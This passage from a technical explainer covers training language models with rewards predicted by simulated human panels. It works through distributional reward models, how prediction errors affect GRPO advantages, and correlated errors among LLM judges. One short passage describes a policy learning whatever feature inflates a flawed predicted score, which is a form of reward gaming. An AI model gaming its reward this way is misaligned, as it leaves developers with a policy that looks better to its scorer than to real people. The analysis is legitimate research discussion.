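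### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$, the loss is

$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

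where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds one from $b$'s. If people are evenly divided about $a$, the model can express this with a large $\sigma_a$, while a standard reward model can only shrink the gap between the rewards.

In 2023, the researchers tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The figure was 13.4% for a version of their model that predicted probabilities for a list of possible rewards and used the 1% quantile as the score. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The disagreement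 in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test provides little evidence about people who follow the same instructions but have different values.

Fang and colleagues later showed that comparisons alone don't determine the means and standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every probability in the loss unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every mean. A developer therefore can't tell from $\sigma$ whether people disagree a lot or a little in absolute terms.

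Those two changes would not affect which response has the best low quantile, but having too few comparisons can. Suppose the only data on a prompt show that 76% of people prefer $a$ to $b$. The model fits this exactly if the means are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ and both standard deviations are 1. It fits equally well if the means are the same but $a$ has a standard deviation of 1.41 and $b$ has a standard deviation of 0. In the first case, $a$ has the higher 10% quantile (−0.28, against −1.28 for $b$). In the second, $b$ does (0, against −0.81 for $a$). Patterns learned from other prompts may favor one fit over the other, but this comparison alone can't distinguish them.

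Asking how strong each preference is helps to fix the scale of the rewards. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) treat a slight preference as a reward gap between 0.5 and 1.5 and a significant one as a larger gap. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would change the predicted number of slight preferences, so the data can rule out that rescaling.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two *anchor labels* for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Then

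$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

so the two probabilities determine both unknowns. On RewardBench, a model trained on MultiPref with anchors was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without them. It also held up better during reinforcement learning, and choosing responses by a low quantile improved their average quality. But other AI models supplied the anchor labels, so part of the improvement probably came from those models' knowledge of what makes a good answer.

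A simulated panel can supply anchors based on human opinion by predicting whether people would call a reply acceptable and whether they would call it good. With the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and the threshold for "good" at 1, if 84% of people call a reply acceptable and 50% call it good, the formulas give a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable, with 50% still calling it good, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation rises to 2. These calculations assume that opinions follow a bell curve, which poorly describes a panel with two opposing camps. For such a panel, the developer can predict the fraction giving each rating and calculate the average, spread or low quantile directly.

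## Which prediction errors change what is learned

A simulated panel's average error doesn't show how much its mistakes will harm training. If a predictor is five points too low on every response, the policy can still learn exactly what it would from a perfect predictor, but scoring just one response eight points too low can push training in the wrong direction. The difference comes from how training turns rewards into changes to the policy.

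### How training compares responses

Developers usually train language models on rewards with *policy-gradient* methods, which repeatedly nudge the policy toward responses that earned more than its average. In the group-relative version, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the simulated panel scores each one, and training subtracts the average score. With $G$ responses, the *advantage* of response $i$ is

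$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a method of this kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The "group" is the set of responses to one prompt, not a group of people.

If the predictor understates approval of every response to a prompt by five percentage points, each share reward and their average fall by 0.05, so the advantages stay the same. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't change this, because a constant added to every reward cancels in the exponential formula for the best policy. The error can also differ between prompts. A predictor could understate approval of every reply to a political prompt by the same large amount and be exactly right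 about recipes, and the policy would still learn the same thing as it would from accurate predictions.

An error cancels only if it is equal for all responses to the same prompt, which is a strict condition. For example, a predictor that exaggerates the public's harshness about politics will probably exaggerate it most for replies that take sides. Cancellation also depends on the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the share, understating every share by the same proportion, such as a tenth, leaves the advantages unchanged, but subtracting five points from every share changes them.

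### The same errors under share and majority rewards

Suppose the policy writes three replies to the basic income question, and 51%, 56% and 90% of the population would approve of them. The table shows their advantages with correct predictions and with two kinds of error. Each cell lists the three advantages in that order.

| Prediction error | Predicted shares | Advantages, share reward | Advantages, majority reward |
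|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51, 0.56, 0.90 | −0.15, −0.10, +0.24 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −0.08 on the 56% reply | 0.51, 0.48, 0.90 | −0.12, −0.15, +0.27 | +0.33, −0.67, +0.33 |
| −0.05 on all three | 0.46, 0.51, 0.85 | −0.15, −0.10, +0.24 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 |

The policy learns nothing from the majority reward when the predictions are correct. All three replies pass, so their advantages are all zero, even though one reply is far more popular than the others.

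The error of −0.08 lowers the 56% reply's predicted share to 48%, so the majority reward counts it as a failure. The 51% and 90% replies tie above it, and training favors them equally. The share reward also wrongly ranks the 56% reply below the 51% reply, but the 90% reply stays well ahead and is still the only one with a positive advantage.

The equal error of −0.05 has no effect on the share advantages. Under the majority reward, it has the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to 55%, so the 51% reply fails. That happens to help here because that reply is the least popular, but the developer has changed the rule without knowing it.

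Large errors on lopsided cases do less harm under the majority reward than under the share reward. If the predictor put the 90% reply at 54%, that reply would earn less than the 56% reply under the share reward, while its majority reward wouldn't change. But developers build simulated panels for contested questions, so many of their cases will be close to 50%, where small errors reverse the predicted majority.

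Rewarding the predicted probability of a majority, without rounding it to 0 or 1, avoids the sudden jump. For a random panel of twelve that settles ties by coin toss, the three replies would earn 0.53, 0.66 and 1.00. The error of −0.08 lowers the 0.66 to 0.45, which reverses the order of the two less popular replies but keeps the most popular one first. Near an even split, this reward still changes about 2.7 times as fast as the approval share, so it magnifies errors there. Above about 85% approval, it barely changes. Cheng and colleagues showed that a model trained on majority labels produces much the same inflated probabilities.

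### Harmless errors and helpful ones

Ranking two responses in the wrong order does little damage if training is making both less likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed mathematically which responses gain probability during policy-gradient training. A response whose reward is below the policy's average generally doesn't gain probability, so a mistake about how far below is usually benign. The exception is a mistake about the best response, which the policy would then fail to learn. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are also benign, because a response's influence on training is proportional to its probability.

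In the example, the 51% and 56% replies both score below average under the share reward, with or without the error of −0.08, so swapping them makes little difference. Under the majority reward, the same error lifts the 51% reply above average, and training starts to favor it.

Some errors speed up learning. Suppose the policy writes a bland reply with 60% approval 30% of the time, an excellent reply with 90% approval 1% of the time, and replies with 20% approval otherwise. Its average share reward is 0.33. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues study, the push toward each reply is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.082 for the bland reply and 0.01 × 0.57 = 0.006 for the excellent one. The policy moves toward the bland reply first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the predictor wrongly scored the bland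 reply at 20%, the policy would move directly toward the excellent one.

The proof assumes a simplified policy and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach both. A share reward likewise gives bland replies partial credit, but this bland reply would get none under a two-thirds threshold. The threshold helps only if the policy sometimes writes a reply that passes it.

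### Errors that simulated members share

A developer might hope that a large simulated panel averages its errors away. It does so only if the members err independently. Let $v$ be the variance of one member's error and $r$ the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the average of $n$ members' errors adds $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides by $n^2$:

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = v\,\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

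With 100 members and independent errors, the result is $0.01v$. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is $0.208v$, about 21 times as much, so the 100 members are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. Adding more members can't bring the result below $0.2v$, so a panel with this correlation is never equivalent to more than five independent members, whatever its size.

Suppose the predicted approval probabilities for individual members are typically off by 20 points. The panel's average would be off by 2 points if the members' errors were independent, but by about 9 if they had a correlation of 0.2. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated between replies, this correlation raises the chance of ranking the 51% reply above the 56% reply from about 4% to 35%. The chance of ranking the 56% reply above the 90% reply stays below 1%.

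For training, it helps to split the error for response $i$ and member $j$ into three parts:

$$e_{ij} = a + b_i + u_{ij}$$

The part $a$ is the same for every member and every response to a prompt, so it cancels under a share reward. The part $u_{ij}$ is specific to one member's judgment of one response, and it averages out in a large panel. The part $b_i$ affects all members' predictions for one response, so it neither cancels nor averages out. For example, a whole simulated panel might miss a condescending tone that real people would notice.

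Training also favors the responses whose errors $b_i$ raise their scores the most. If the policy writes sixteen equally good responses and the panel's average is typically off by 9 points, the top-scoring response will look about 16 points better than it is. With errors of 2 points, it would look only 3.5 points better. Over many rounds, the policy can learn whatever feature inflates the predicted score.

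Panel members simulated by one model share errors because the same network reads the response each time. If the model misunderstands a response, asking it to answer as a retired nurse and then as a student doesn't correct the misunderstanding. The personas also add a common error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from a real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The synthetic answers were closer than the real ones to what is typical for each profile, as though the model had applied one simple rule to a handful of cues. They varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

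Most directly measured error correlations are well above 0.2. When one model played several personas in a fact-checking task, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.52 to 0.86 between pairs of personas. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) found lower average correlations, 0.39 and 0.46, for two sets of personas that judged how similar stories were.

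Repeated answers from one model can be almost interchangeable. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors had been random on each question. Letting the models debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but none of the shared error. A developer who adds discussion to a simulated panel could therefore mistake growing agreement for growing accuracy.

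Using different models helps, but their answers are still correlated, at 0.59 in the same study. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine contradicted the human majority on 5% of the items, whereas independent errors would have led to this on fewer than one item in a thousand. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

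These correlations may overstate the harm to a share reward. They come from comparisons across questions, so they include errors that are the same for every response to a prompt, which would cancel under a share reward. Most of the tasks also have right answers. Under a majority reward, no errors cancel, so the full correlation matters.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the vote fractions of 32 models on three language tasks with the distributions of human labels. The 32 votes matched those distributions about as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen human labels would, and they estimated that adding more models of the same kind would never raise that figure above 4.0. Choosing models for variety helped, as replacing one or two accurate but redundant models in a small panel with lower-ranked ones improved both the match to the human distribution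 and the accuracy of the majority vote.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) develops a method for deciding how many simulated answers to use. The method computes confidence intervals from increasingly large simulated samples on questions with known human results, and stops when the intervals begin to miss the human average too often. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on 385 opinion questions, the most of the eight models tested, all of which are now old. When the models had to predict whether students would answer school mathematics questions correctly, none was worth much more than 20 people. A random sample of 58 people would estimate an even split with a standard error of 6.6 points, which is small enough to separate the 90% reply from the others but not the 51% reply from the 56% one.

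### Confusing one person with another

Shuffling predictions among people leaves the totals unchanged, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* also notes. Errors about who holds which view therefore don't affect a share reward, a majority reward, an average rating or a low quantile. A developer who uses one of these rules can tolerate digital twins' poor predictions of individuals, as long as the totals are right.

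Mixing up the verdicts of people in different groups does affect a reward that depends on group averages. In the earlier example with two groups, the lowest-group reward was 0.10 for response X and 0.55 for response Y. If the predictor reassigned everyone's verdicts at random, both groups would appear to give X 62% and Y 57%, and the reward would favor X. Swapping the verdicts of two people in the same group doesn't affect this reward, but it would affect one that gives extra weight to people who have often been outvoted.

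Partial confusion is less damaging than this suggests. In the example, the ranking reverses only when the predictor reassigns more than 90% of the population. A predictor that reassigned about 79% would explain 4.4% of the variance in people's departures from the average, as Ahn and colleagues found for GPT-4.1. Y would still rank higher, but its lead would shrink from 0.45 to about 0.06, and a modest error on either response could then reverse the ranking.

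Real errors are probably worse than random confusion because they fall more heavily on some groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models with US answers to the World Values Survey, using more than 70,000 person-question pairs. Describing the person in the prompt did not clearly improve the results overall. It hardly changed the results for most questions, but it disproportionately distorted those for a few questions and some underrepresented groups. A 15-point error about a group with 20% of the population moves a share reward by only 3 points. If that group has the lowest approval, the same error can move the lowest-group reward by the full 15. The lowest-group reward, which is meant to protect small groups, therefore relies most on the predictions that are most likely to be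 wrong.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the fraction of response pairs it orders correctly. It doesn't measure how far apart the model scores them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards across a policy's own responses to a prompt, makes policy-gradient training slow, however accurate the ranking. The minimum time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long.

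They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true standard of quality. Five other reward models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores. The policy trained on the sixth improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true standard. The table shows how well different properties of the rewards predicted true improvement after one pass.

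| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from a comparison of only a few reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate and nearly flat, so they don't show that accuracy is bad. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy trained on inaccurate rewards stops improving sooner and may get worse. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another.

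A simulated panel can easily have the same problem. Predictors often give shares too close to the middle of the range, as the fraction model did on tweets where annotators agreed. If a predictor gave the three basic income replies shares of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.55, it would rank them correctly, but the advantage of the best reply would be 0.03 instead of 0.24. Even a correct majority reward has no variance when every response passes.

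GRPO partly compensates for a compressed signal by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, but this also amplifies noise. If three equally popular replies have predicted shares of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, the lowest and highest get advantages of −1.22 and +1.22, almost as large as the 1.40 for the 90% reply in the original example. Dropping prompts whose predicted shares differ by less than the predictor's usual error would avoid training on such differences.

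Later studies also found that ranking accuracy poorly predicts how well a trained policy performs. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the policies' improvement. They also tested a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking mistake if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons and found that accuracy again predicted the policy's quality poorly. A score that also required sound reasons predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.95 on one dataset.

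More suitable test cases can make accuracy more informative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by a particular user's preferences, and reports that its scores track the quality of the resulting policies much more closely than other benchmarks do. For a simulated panel, the most relevant test is whether it predicts the real differences in approval between several responses that the current policy wrote to the same prompt. Razin et al. and Shang et al. both measured quality with a reward model that gives each response a single score for everyone, so their figures may not apply to responses that people disagree about.

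### Spending human labels on the worst predictions

A developer can correct some errors by asking real people, but must choose whom to ask and what to ask them about. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called *welfare-aware preference acquisition*. An AI model first predicts which of two responses each person would prefer. A limited number of human labels then replace some of these predictions, and the policy trains on the mixture.

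The method scores how well the training data represent each person. Let $\hat{q}_{ij}$ be the predicted probability that person $j$ prefers the first response in comparison $i$, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. If there are $M$ comparisons per person and $S_j$ is the set that person $j$ has labeled, the person's utility is

$$U_j = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \notin S_j} \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{q}_{ij} - v_{ij})^2\right]$$

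This quantity is one minus the person's average Brier score, counting the error as zero for comparisons they labeled. Because each label compares two responses to the same prompt, any error that is equal for both responses has already canceled out.

The developer then chooses how to add up the utilities. With a plain average, labels go wherever they remove the most error. Ding and colleagues also use a curved function that favors people whose views the data represent badly, and can give a chosen group extra weight. In their main setting, reducing the error for someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same reduction for someone at 0.85. Members of the chosen group also count double in that setting.

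The true error is unknown before anyone answers, so three larger models are used to estimate it. If their average probability is $\mu$, the expected squared error of the original prediction $\hat{q}$ is $\mu(1-\hat{q})^2 + (1-\mu)\hat{q}^2$. If the original prediction is 90% and the larger models average 40%, the expected error is 0.49, whereas a prediction of 50% has an expected error of 0.25 for any $\mu$. The method therefore asks people about confident predictions that look wrong before uncertain ones.

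In Ding and colleagues' experiments, their method chose 20% of the comparisons for labeling. Policies trained entirely on true labels predicted people's preferences on new comparisons better than policies trained entirely on simulated labels, and the method closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The strongest alternative closed 50% to 59%, and choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain predictions closed 40% to 49%. Predictions also improved for people who had contributed no labels.

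However, the people in these experiments were invented personas, and the "human labels" were the dataset's synthetic answers, so the result doesn't show how much noisy human answers would recover. The method's lead over the strongest alternative was also small, at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of utility. The policies learned directly from the labeled pairs through direct preference optimization, without the group-relative step described above.

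Changing which personas were favored had a large effect on the training data but little effect on the policy. With the plain average, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas gave them over a third of the labels and raised their utility by 9 to 10 points. After training, each measure of utility differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the priorities. In a small test, 13 human raters judged how well the policies' written responses suited particular personas. The policies trained with 20% true labels and with all true labels had about the same average rank, but the one trained with all true labels ranked first more often, 38% of the time against 27%.

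### Errors by target and reward rule

The table shows which predictions each kind of error makes wrong and what it does to three rewards.

| Error | Targets it makes wrong | Share reward | Majority reward | Lowest-group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all responses to a prompt | Individual verdicts and share; majority if a share crosses 50% | Cancels | Changes any response that crosses 50% | Cancels if equal in every group |
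| Specific to one response, shared by all members | Individual verdicts and share; majority if the share crosses 50% | Remains and can reorder responses | Matters only if the share crosses 50% | Remains and can reorder responses |
| Independent between members | Individual verdicts; share slightly; majority in close votes | Mostly averages out | Averages out except near 50% | Averages out more slowly in small groups |
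| Exchanges members of the same group | Individual verdicts | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Exchanges members of different groups | Individual verdicts and group shares | No effect | No effect | Can reverse the ranking |
| Concentrated in a small group | That group's verdicts and share; overall share slightly | Shrinks with the group's size | Matters only near 50% | Counts in full if the group is lowest |
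| Pulls every share toward 50% | Individual probabilities and share | Keeps the order but weakens the signal | No effect | Keeps the order but weakens the signal |
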